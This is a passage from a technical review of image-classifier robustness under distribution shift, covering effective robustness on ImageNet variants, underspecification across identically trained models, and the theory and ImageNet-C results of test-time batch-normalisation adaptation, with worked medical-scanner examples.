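where a and b are fitted constants. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above this expectation,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted set. A model on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

For example, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, to 79.7%. Its accuracy drops only 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

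On ImageNet-V2, the line explains nearly all the variation between ordinarily trained models (r² = 1.00). The fit is almost as good on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.95 each) and weaker on YTBB-Robust (0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's less well. Better architectures raised accuracy on shifted images, but mostly by the amount the line predicts from their higher ordinary accuracy.

ImageNet-A behaves differently because its designers chose pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 are close to guessing on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Better networks soon did well on it, so it is not a lasting measure of difficulty.

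A method with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily useful, since it can lower both accuracies and still end up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. One method they tested was adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where they scored models on the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, so a user would have been better off without the method.

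### Corruption scores and natural shifts

The testbed also shows whether models that resist corruptions lie above the line on real photographs. The table gives some of Taori and colleagues' figures for individual models. Accuracies are in percent, and effective robustness is measured on ImageNet-V2 in percentage points.

| Model and training | Accuracy, ImageNet | Average accuracy under corruptions | Effective robustness |
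|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.1 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 53.5 | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 60.8 | +1.6 |
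| BiT ResNet-101x3, larger ImageNet collection | 84.8 | 63.4 | −1.4 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raises ResNet-50's accuracy under corruptions by nearly 17 points, but its ImageNet-V2 accuracy remains about what its ordinary accuracy predicts. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes has about the same ordinary accuracy as this augmented ResNet-50 and is 11 points less accurate under corruptions, yet it has the highest effective robustness in the table.

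Across all the models with a robustness measure or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness under corruptions and on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. Chance differences between models may have lowered this figure somewhat. The testbed's four ResNet-50s with ordinary training on the full ImageNet training set range in effective robustness from −0.8 to +0.3. Most models lie within two points of the line, so chance differences of this size would weaken any correlation. They also make DeepAugment's +0.7 weak evidence of a benefit.

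The correlation also depends on the natural dataset. It was −0.01 on ObjectNet, but 0.61 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 on those from YTBB-Robust. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on the YTBB frames, which come from YouTube, by 6.3 points. Web video is compressed and often blurred by movement, so these datasets may contain real versions of some ImageNet-C corruptions, though Taori and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the higher correlations.

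They also looked for a single synthetic test that could reliably stand in for natural ones, but found none. Accuracy under brightness changes predicted accuracy on several natural sets better than most corruptions did, but training on brightness changes did not help. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an effective robustness of −0.3, against −0.4 for a baseline without this training. Models that handle brightness changes well may also do well on natural sets without either ability causing the other.

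Training on more data was the only intervention that helped on several natural sets, and the gains were small and irregular. The Google-trained ResNet-101 in the table gained nothing from 300 million images. The ResNet-152 and the BiT network were both trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has up to 21,841 classes, but one is two points above the line and the other is more than one point below it. The amount of data evidently does not determine the outcome by itself. Taori and colleagues suspect that variety matters, but they could not establish when or why extra data helps.

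### Real blur, artistic pictures and French shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues built test sets that each represent a more specific kind of change. For one of them, Real Blurry Images, they searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They could then compare real blur with the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

They also collected StreetView StoreFronts, a set of shopfront images from Google Street View. They trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, then changed the year, the camera system or the country, one at a time.

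The table gives error rates in percent. The simulated-blur column averages the four ImageNet-C blurs, and the last column shows the networks' errors on shopfronts in France.

| Network | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| with speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| with style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
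| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| with both AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – |
| pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 | – |

The networks rank in much the same order on simulated and real blur. The published error rates for the ten networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared, two of which are not shown here, give a rank correlation of about 0.94. General accuracy can't explain the best result, because the network trained with both augmentations has an error rate seven percentage points lower than ResNet-50's on real blur but slightly higher on clean ImageNet (24.2% against 23.9%).

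However, the same network improves by 20 points on the simulated pictures, so only about a third of that gain appears on real photographs. AugMix keeps about 40% of its gain, while ResNet-152 and the network with extra pre-training each keep more than 60%. This resembles the partial loss that Mintun and colleagues found on dissimilar corruptions. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the ranking of networks with error rates between 54% and 55% is not reliable.

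Augmentation also clearly helps on ImageNet-R, even though the dataset contains drawings and sculptures rather than corrupted photographs. These images lack the natural surface textures that ImageNet networks rely on. AugMix and DeepAugment distort textures during training, which probably makes a network use shape as well.

On the shopfronts, an older camera or a different year made little difference, but errors roughly doubled in France and none of the tested augmentations helped much. French shops have different architecture and shopfront designs, and adding noise or blur to training images does not teach a network those differences. DeepAugment slightly increased the error in France, although it also increased the error on North American shops by three points.

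### Whether the two studies disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim, made in an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper, that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. The published version makes a weaker claim, that robustness often fails to transfer to natural shifts and that an average over many corruptions does not predict robustness to natural shifts. It explicitly allows that particular corruptions might predict particular natural shifts.

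Its analysis of ImageNet-R agrees with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on that set. On ImageNet-V2, neither of the two networks trained this way is more than 0.3 points above the line. The same methods therefore help a lot with one natural shift and hardly at all with another, regardless of which group measures the effect.

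Most of the apparent conflict comes from calling very different changes "natural". Augmentation seems to help when the shift alters texture, sharpness or compression, but it does little when the shift alters which objects, scenes or places appear. This fits Mintun and colleagues' suggestion that gains carry over where the synthetic change resembles the real one, but neither study measured that resemblance, so the explanation is provisional.

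The groups still differ in how far they generalise from their results. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their evidence supports this for blur, one of the benchmark's four families. They did not collect real counterparts for its noise, weather or digital corruptions, and their shopfront images show a shift that the benchmark's favoured methods do not address. The blur scores are therefore of some use to a developer who expects out-of-focus pictures, but the overall score is unlikely to help much with deployment in a new country.

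### Identically trained models that fail differently

Comparisons of published models usually include one trained copy of each. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how much copies of the same model differ. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the network's initial weights.

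On ordinary ImageNet pictures the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most severe pixelation in ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so 17% and 22% would both be unremarkable results. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for contrast and 0.3 for brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy under any of these corruptions, and neither did its accuracy under another corruption.

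D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. This differs from learning something misleading from the training data, as in their example of a skin classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks helped on the training data, so any accurate classifier would tend to use them. With underspecification, some models happen to learn features that hold up in the new setting and others do not, and the ordinary test gives a developer no way to choose between them.

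Larger models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a large network pre-trained on 300 million Google images. The copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which rose to 1.9 points under severe contrast corruption. All 30 copies started from the same pre-trained network, so the experiment does not measure variation from pre-training.

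The effect on ObjectNet was smaller. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT, though this is still more than on ordinary pictures. Individual predictions differed more than average accuracy did. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels for 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some of this disagreement follows from the low accuracy on ObjectNet, about 26%, because wrong answers can differ in many ways. But the choice of copy can still change the label a user gets for a particular picture, even when overall accuracy is nearly the same.

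D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They tested the copies on images from four types of camera that were in the training data and one that was absent from it. AUROC varied more between the copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and by more than the smaller number of images from that camera would explain (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera that chose between these two using the usual test results would not have known that their confidence scores meant different things on its images.

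A similar experiment with ten skin classifiers gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies within some skin types, but small samples could explain this for three of the four types tested. The result for the fourth type (p = 0.03) could be chance, since it was one of four tests.

Deliberate training choices add further variation. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compared face classifiers that differed in architecture, learning rate and batch size. Their accuracies varied over a range about three times as wide on a face dataset from another source as on ordinary test data.

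Seeds can also matter when a model adapts during use. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an entropy-minimisation method, which trains a few parameters at test time to make predictions more confident. Five runs on severe zoom blur, one image at a time, ended with almost equal entropy but accuracies from 32.9% to 45.1%, so the best run could not be identified from its entropy. This result concerns trained parameters, so it doesn't directly apply to methods that only recompute normalisation statistics.

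### Web-scale models and practical datasets

Models have changed considerably since 2020. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and many later models learned from images paired with captions, but none of the 204 models in the testbed did. The testbed does include networks trained on up to a billion Instagram images, and their results show how hard it is to interpret gains from web data.

On ImageNet-R, Instagram pre-training cut the error of a ResNeXt-101 from 57.5% to 24.2%, a far larger gain than any augmentation achieved. But Instagram contains many artistic pictures, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately excluded, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for a network trained on Instagram. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million pictures from the ImageNet project, reduced ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points. Li and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet-C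 with web-trained models can therefore also apply to natural test sets.

The fitted line also has a different meaning for such models. Taori and colleagues fitted it to networks trained only on ImageNet, whose ordinary test pictures closely resemble their training data. For a model trained on web pictures, both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 come from outside its training collection. If it scores 70% on each, its effective robustness by the 2020 line is more than ten points, but the equal scores might only show that the two collections are equally familiar to it. It could still lose accuracy on pictures that differ from its own training data.

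For this reason, a model from 2025 or 2026 that lies above the old line is not necessarily more robust, and the testbed can't show whether newer models follow a line of their own. Testing that would require many models with similar training data and separate tests inside and outside that data. Li and colleagues' two transformers score nearly the same on clean ImageNet but very differently on LAION-C, which is some reason to doubt that newer models follow such a line, at least for artificial distortions. Scores for a few recent models, such as DINOv3, are weak evidence about the general relation.

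It is also unclear whether progress on ImageNet helps with datasets gathered for practical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' fourth set, DeepFashion Remixed, partly addresses this. It contains photographs of clothing, and its test sets vary garment size, how much of the garment is hidden, viewpoint and zoom. The metric is mean average precision, which suits pictures with several items, and higher scores are better.

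ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under the training conditions and 55.1 on average under the changed ones. ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 80.0 and 57.1. Pre-training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its scores to 80.8 and 58.3, and using AugMix raised them to 80.4 and 57.3. These improvements carried over to the clothing task, but scores still fell by about 23 points under the changed conditions, so a shop would see the same drop when customers photograph clothes differently.

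ResNet-50's poor results compared with AlexNet's on MedMNIST-C suggest that progress on ImageNet may not carry over at all to very different images. Data from other hospitals is a more direct test than synthetic corruptions.

### What a trend across models says about one model

If a new method raises accuracy on ObjectNet, researchers can use the line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy to check whether the method did more than raise accuracy in general. When the trend is strong, a team choosing a model to deploy can also reasonably shortlist models by their ordinary accuracy.

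The linear trend is much less useful for predicting how the chosen model will perform in a new place. Each line describes one pair of datasets, so an excellent fit between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 doesn't provide a line for a particular hospital or factory. To fit one, the team would need labelled pictures from that place, and it could use those to measure the model's accuracy there directly.

Correctly predicting a model's average accuracy would still leave its subgroup results, false alarms and calibration unknown. In the retinal networks, calibration on a new camera differed even between identically trained copies.

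A correlation across models also doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed one of them, as the brightness example illustrates. The developer has to make the change and test the changed copy, preferably on labelled pictures from the intended setting. The test set need not be very large. D'Amour and colleagues had 287 images from the unfamiliar retinal camera, and these revealed differences between the copies that 3,712 ordinary test images had not.

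## Theory: what replacing normalisation statistics can correct

Test-time normalisation needs only unlabelled images, which are available as soon as the classifier is in use at a new hospital or factory, whereas labelled ones take time to collect. Much of what the method can and cannot correct follows from simple algebra.

### The algorithm

Ioffe and Szegedy only planned to try new statistics on new data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, turned the idea into a method, which they called adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN). It starts from a trained network and a set of unlabelled target images:

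1. Pass the images through the network as far as the first batch-normalisation layer.
2. In each channel, compute the mean and variance of the values over all images and all positions.
3. Normalise the channel with these two numbers instead of the frozen ones, then apply the learned γ and β as before.
4. Go on to the next normalisation layer and repeat, until the last layer of the network produces the labels.

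The order matters because new statistics in one layer change the values that reach the next. In common software, a developer can do all this by switching only the normalisation layers from prediction mode back to training mode.

Versions of the method differ mainly in which images supply the statistics. AdaBN uses the whole target set. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) compute new statistics for each batch and call this prediction-time batch normalisation. They point out that large services already process images in batches to use hardware efficiently. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) calls the same per-batch procedure BN-adapt. Another version keeps a running average over the images seen so far, so it can handle images that arrive one at a time. With per-batch statistics,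 a patient's result depends on which other images are in the batch, as it would in training.

Li, Wang and colleagues hypothesised that a network's weights store what it has learned about the labels, while its normalisation statistics describe where the images came from. In a pilot experiment, they took batches of 64 images from two collections with the same classes and recorded the mean and variance of every channel in one layer. A linear classifier using these numbers identified almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. The statistics therefore carry information about the source of the images, but they may also carry information about the classes, because the experiment did not vary the class proportions to test this.

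### Blending old and new statistics

A small batch gives unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the two sets. Write μ_s and σ_s² for the frozen source statistics, and μ_b and σ_b² for those of a batch of n images. The network then normalises with

μ̄ = (N / (N + n)) μ_s + (n / (N + n)) μ_b
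σ̄² = (N / (N + n)) σ_s² + (n / (N + n)) σ_b².

The constant N is a pseudo-sample size, meaning that the source statistics count as much as N images. Setting N = 0 uses the batch statistics alone, and a very large N gives back the frozen statistics. With N = 16 and a single image, the source statistics have a weight of 16/17, or 94%. Schneider and colleagues suggest values of N from 8 to 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

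To study the choice of N, they asked how far the blended statistics are likely to be from the true target statistics, μ_t and σ_t². They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which describes how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into another. For two normal distributions, the square of this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. They could not calculate the expected distance exactly because it contains the average of a square root, so they proved lower and upper bounds on it.

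Both bounds contain the same trade-off, which is easiest to see for the mean. The expected squared error of μ̄ is

(N / (N + n))² (μ_t − μ_s)² + (n / (N + n)²) σ_t².

The first term, the bias from the old statistics, grows with N. The second, the random error from estimating a mean from few images, shrinks as N grows. The table gives their sum for a batch of eight and a channel with standard deviation 1.

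| True change in the mean | N = 0 | N = 8 | N = 32 | Frozen statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.03 | 2.57 | 4.00 |

After a small change, the batch alone is worse than the frozen statistics, and a blend that leans towards the old values is slightly better than either, but any substantial weight on the old values does harm when the change is large. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best N for the mean as σ_t² / (μ_t − μ_s)², which is 25 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. This value is the same for every batch size, but it depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

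*Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (Kimura, 2025) derives a similar optimal weight that also allows for error in the source statistics. It adds a correction for skewed distributions, but the simpler formula is already exact for independent samples, because the expected squared error of a weighted average then depends only on bias and variance. A further theorem bounds the adapted network's expected loss by its loss with the training statistics plus a term for the shift and the estimation error. This bound limits the harm adapting can do, but it does not prove that adapting helps.

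Both analyses treat the values in a channel as independent draws. But neighbouring positions in an image usually have similar values, so a batch holds far less information than the same number of independent draws would.

A more serious limitation is that both analyses judge success by how close the blended statistics are to the true target statistics. As the batch grows, Schneider and colleagues' bounds fall to zero and Kimura's optimal weighting puts all the weight on the batch. Schneider and colleagues found that a larger distance between source and target statistics was associated with a higher error rate on ImageNet-C, and their model assumes this relationship is linear. That is plausible when an algorithm corrupts the same set of photographs each time. When the patients change as well, the distance can fall to zero while the error rate rises.

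### What the method removes exactly

Suppose a new scanner changes every value x in a channel to ax + b, with the same positive a and the same b for all images and positions. If the channel had mean μ and standard deviation σ before, it now has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. Normalising with the new statistics gives

((ax + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

apart from the small constant ε. Both a and b cancel, and the next layer receives the values it would have received from the old scanner. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, identify this as the best case for AdaBN.

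A real camera changes the channels indirectly, by changing pixels. The first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of pixels. If a camera multiplies every pixel by a and adds b, each weighted sum is also multiplied by a and gains a constant, so the first normalisation layer cancels the change. The exceptions are pixels too bright or too dark to record, and the edges of the picture, where networks usually pad with zeros. The layer also cancels a colour cast that adds a fixed amount of red, but it does not exactly cancel one that multiplies red by more than blue, because that changes the proportions in which the colours enter the sum.

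Noise, blur and fog do not have this simple form, so the correction is only approximate for them. Burns and Steinhardt explain why it might still help. If every picture becomes greener and the network associates green with frogs, a moderately green picture is no longer evidence of a frog, and subtracting the new mean accounts for this. If blur weakens every edge, an edge-detecting channel produces smaller values, and dividing by the new standard deviation returns them to the range the next layer was trained on. They conclude that the method should help most when texture and style change, which agrees with its large measured gains on ImageNet-C and small ones on several natural test sets.

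### What it leaves uncorrected

Rescaling cannot restore detail that the image has lost. A blurred edge produces a weak signal, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation amplifies that signal and any noise equally. If the noise is as large as the difference between two classes before normalisation, it will still be as large as that difference afterwards.

The method also does not correct changes in the correlations between channels, because it normalises each channel separately. Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the next layer uses their difference. The difference has variance 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the correlation falls to zero on the target images, this variance rises to 2, even though each channel's mean and variance are unchanged. A later normalisation layer can reduce this variance, but it can't separate the added variation from the useful signal.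 Li, Wang and colleagues considered correcting correlations as well, but decided against it because a batch usually has fewer images than the layer has channels, which makes the necessary matrix impossible to invert, and because the correction would require a lot of computation in every layer.

Replacing the normalisation statistics leaves the weights fixed, so a network that never learned to detect a new kind of implant still won't detect one. The network also keeps any misleading feature it has learned, such as the ink marks around skin lesions that D'Amour and colleagues described. The new statistics might even make this worse. In a clinic where nobody draws on the skin, a channel that responds to ink would vary very little, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation would amplify whatever variation remained.

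The exact cancellation also requires a and b to be the same at every position and in every image. Burns and Steinhardt give an example where only part of the image changes, using a channel with two positions. The first averages 2 for one class and 6 for the other, and the classifier separates them with a threshold at 4. The second is always around 4, and the classifier doesn't use it. A black border that sets the second position to zero should therefore not affect accuracy. But it lowers the channel's mean from 4 to 2, and restoring the mean to 4 adds 2 to both positions. The lower class then averages exactly 4, so the classifier mislabels half of it. Adding a wide black border to real photographs also made AdaBN less accurate than the frozen network. The dark corners that some dermatoscopes leave could well have a similar effect.

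*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that the success of earlier test-time methods may depend on: the test images all have the same type of shift, they arrive in batches, and the classes are equally common throughout. The last condition can matter a great deal in a hospital.

### A new scanner or different patients

In a simple example, a classifier has a single channel, whose value z is Gaussian with mean −1 in normal tissue and +1 in tumours, and standard deviation 0.5 in both. The developer trains on equal numbers of each, so the frozen mean is 0, and the classifier raises an alarm when z is above that mean. An image of normal tissue triggers a false alarm when its z is more than two standard deviations above the class mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. By symmetry, the classifier also misses 2.3% of tumours.

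The hospital then buys a scanner that turns z into 1.5z + 2. Normal tissue now has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.75. With the frozen mean of 0, 74.8% of normal images raise an alarm. In a large batch with equal numbers of normal and tumour images, the recomputed mean is 2. This is again two standard deviations above the mean for normal tissue, so recomputing the statistics brings the false-alarm rate back to 2.3%.

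Now suppose that the hospital keeps its old scanner but uses the classifier on patients of whom 10% have tumours. The batch mean is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, which is only 0.4 standard deviations above the average for normal tissue. False alarms rise to 34.5%, although the images of each kind of tissue are the same as in training. Among the 900 healthy patients in a group of 1,000, the recomputed statistics produce about 310 false alarms, compared with about 20 for the frozen ones. They also allow the classifier to find about two tumours that it would miss with the frozen statistics.

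The table gives the percentage of normal images that raise an alarm. It assumes batches so large that random error in the statistics is negligible. The blend uses N = n, so old and new statistics count equally.

| Scanner and patients | Frozen statistics | Batch statistics | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, half tumours | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New scanner, half tumours | 74.8 | 2.3 | 25.2 |
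| Old scanner, 10% tumours | 2.3 | 34.5 | 11.5 |
| New scanner, 10% tumours | 74.8 | 34.5 | 55.3 |
| Old scanner, no tumours | 2.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 |

With batch statistics, a change of scanner cancels exactly, so the false-alarm rate depends only on the patients. In a batch with no tumours, half of the images are above the batch mean, so half of the patients get a false alarm. With frozen statistics, the rate depends only on the scanner. Blending the two reduces the worst errors of each, but the rate is then affected by changes in both the patients and the scanner.

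Burns and Steinhardt give an example of the same kind, with classes centred on −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. When the lower class makes up seven eighths of the target data, correcting the mean moves that class's centre from −2 to −0.5, and its error rate rises from 2.3% to 30.9%. Accuracy measured on real networks also falls as a batch contains fewer classes, which is consistent with the calculation.

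When tumours are rare, recomputing the statistics moves the threshold in the wrong direction. To minimise total errors, a classifier should require stronger evidence before predicting a tumour. With 10% tumours, Bayes' rule puts the best threshold at about +0.27, but recomputing the statistics lowers it from 0 to −0.8.

AUROC would not show any of this, because all three methods keep the images of a large batch in the same order. It is 99.8% in every cell of the table where it is defined. In a deep network, however, the order of the final scores may change, because the network normalises many times between other operations.

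Mixing scanners in one batch causes errors even when the classes are balanced. If half the images come from each scanner, the batch mean is 1. The classifier then misses half of the tumours on the old scanner and flags 25.2% of normal images on the new one as tumours. Computing statistics separately for each scanner would avoid both errors, provided that the scanner that produced each image is known.

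A change in the proportions of subgroups within a class can have the same effect. In another of Burns and Steinhardt's examples, one class consists of two equally common groups centred on −9 and −1, and the threshold is 0. If the first group grows to three quarters of the class, restoring the original mean and variance moves the second group from −1 to about +1.9, and the classifier mislabels most of it. The groups could be older and younger patients, or two stages of a disease. Adaptation could therefore harm one age group even if disease is as common as it was in training.

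### Why a batch's statistics cannot settle the matter

In the example with the old scanner and 10% tumours, the batch has mean −0.8 and variance 0.61. A different hospital could get the same mean and variance from a balanced set of patients and a scanner that turns z into about 0.70z − 0.8.

In the first hospital, where the patients changed, the threshold should stay at 0 or rise slightly, and lowering it to −0.8 raises the false-alarm rate to 34.5%. In the second, where the scanner changed, −0.8 is the best threshold, and leaving it at 0 would miss 61% of tumours. Any method that uses only the mean and variance must set the same threshold in both hospitals. The midpoint, −0.4, gives a false-alarm rate of 11.5% in the first and misses about 20% of tumours in the second.

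A larger batch doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of the same two numbers more precise. Aiming for the true target statistics also fails here. With unlimited data from the first hospital, the blend given by Kimura's formula has no error in its mean, but the classifier still raises an alarm for more than a third of healthy patients.

Schneider and colleagues' advice to shuffle the test images, so that each batch's statistics average over the classes, relates to the same assumption. Shuffling helps if a test set is sorted by class, but it can't change the class proportions of the whole set, for example from 10% tumours to 50%. A clinic that classifies images as patients arrive also can't shuffle them with images from future patients.

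The full set of values in the batch could separate the two explanations in this example. A histogram would show two equal peaks for the balanced hospital, and one peak nine times the size of the other for the hospital where tumours are rare. Test-time normalisation uses only each channel's mean and variance, so it discards this difference. In a real network, the statistics of thousands of channels taken together may help to separate the explanations, but the method treats each channel separately and doesn't use this information.

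Even the complete distribution of unlabelled values is not always enough to correct a shift. Suppose a scanner stored its images as negatives, so that z became −z. With balanced classes, the distribution of z would not change, but every tumour would look like normal tissue and vice versa.

### When adaptation can be proved to succeed

Burns and Steinhardt cite impossibility theorems from 2010 showing that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Success is still not guaranteed if the source and target images have nearly the same distribution, or if some available classifier does well on both. A proof that adaptation works therefore needs stronger assumptions, and recent papers state theirs explicitly.

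Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to clean up images before they reach it. The second network learns to make the overall distribution of the classifier's features match their distribution on the unlabelled training images. This comparison covers more than means and variances, so it can detect changes that test-time normalisation ignores.

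They also illustrate how a perfect match can go wrong, using two crescent-shaped classes that fit together so that a half turn places each on top of the other. If the target data are a rotated copy of the source data, two rotations align them with the source data equally well, but one of them swaps the classes.

Danda and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, matching the distributions is equivalent to learning from pairs of clean and corrupted images, which would also align the classes. One condition is that training starts close enough to the right answer. They argue that leaving the images unchanged is a good enough start, because a classifier that still does reasonably well on the shifted images can't have its classes swapped. This seems reasonable for mild corruptions but less so for severe ones. The proof also assumes that each target image is a corrupted version of an image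 from the source distribution. Class proportions are then the same in both distributions, so the proof doesn't cover the hospital with 10% tumours.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, study methods that train parameters at test time, such as entropy minimisation. They define recovery complexity as the number of steps a method needs after a shift before its excess error stays below a chosen level with high probability. They prove a lower bound on this number for any method and an upper bound for a particular algorithm, and the two bounds grow at the same rate. A stricter error target requires a longer recovery, which is a problem if the images change again before it is complete.

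Their main assumption is that the unlabelled objective points in roughly the right direction. In symbols, if ψ is the quantity the method reduces without labels and ℓ is the true loss, then

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ, with α > 0 and ζ ≥ 0.

The left side measures how well the two directions of improvement agree, and ζ allows for some disagreement. Unlabelled images alone cannot confirm that the condition holds. Zhou and colleagues also define excess error relative to the best parameters that can be found near the starting point by optimising the unlabelled objective. A method can therefore recover fully by this definition and still make many mistakes if that objective is a poor guide to accuracy.

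One of their results probably has a counterpart for normalisation statistics. When successive images resemble each other, a batch of B images is only as informative as a smaller batch of independent ones. Their formula for the reduced size is

B_eff = B / C, with C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ),

where ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the resemblance fades. If ϱ is 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 100 counts as 20. They derive this for the gradients used in training, and test-time normalisation has no gradients. But a mean over 100 frames from one ultrasound examination is also less reliable than a mean over 100 patients, and a longer recording of the same patient does little to improve it.

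All these proofs depend on information from outside the batch, which a hospital sometimes has. In the scanner example, the hospital would only need to know what proportion of the batch had tumours. If this was 10%, it could calculate from the training data that the old scanner would have given a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.78. On the new scanner, the batch has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.17, so a = 1.17 / 0.78 = 1.5 and b = 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2, which are exactly the changes the scanner made. The hospital could then undo them and keep false alarms at 2.3%. A test object imaged on both scanners could supply the same information without estimating how common tumours are.

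## Laboratory tests of test-time normalisation on ImageNet variants

In 2020, two groups independently measured how much recomputing normalisation statistics at test time helps on ImageNet-C. This benchmark suits the method because the images in each of its test sets all share one corruption. Both groups also tried test sets without a single shared corruption, where the gains were usually smaller or absent.

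### Gains on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues split the 50,000 images for each corruption and severity into batches, and let the network use a whole batch before labelling any image in it. They compared frozen statistics with partial and full adaptation. In partial adaptation, the network blended the frozen statistics with new ones from batches of eight images, using a weighting chosen on the benchmark's four tuning corruptions. In full adaptation, it used only new statistics, computed from the whole test set or from about 4,000 images.

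For an ordinary ResNet-50, full adaptation lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network's accuracy on clean images is 76.1%, so adaptation recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to the corruptions. Error fell on all 15 corruptions. Schneider and colleagues also tested 25 networks with different architectures from a widely used software library. Adaptation lowered the mCE for all of them, typically by about ten points.

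The table gives the mCE in percent for ResNet-50s with different kinds of training.

| Training method | Frozen statistics | Partial adaptation | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
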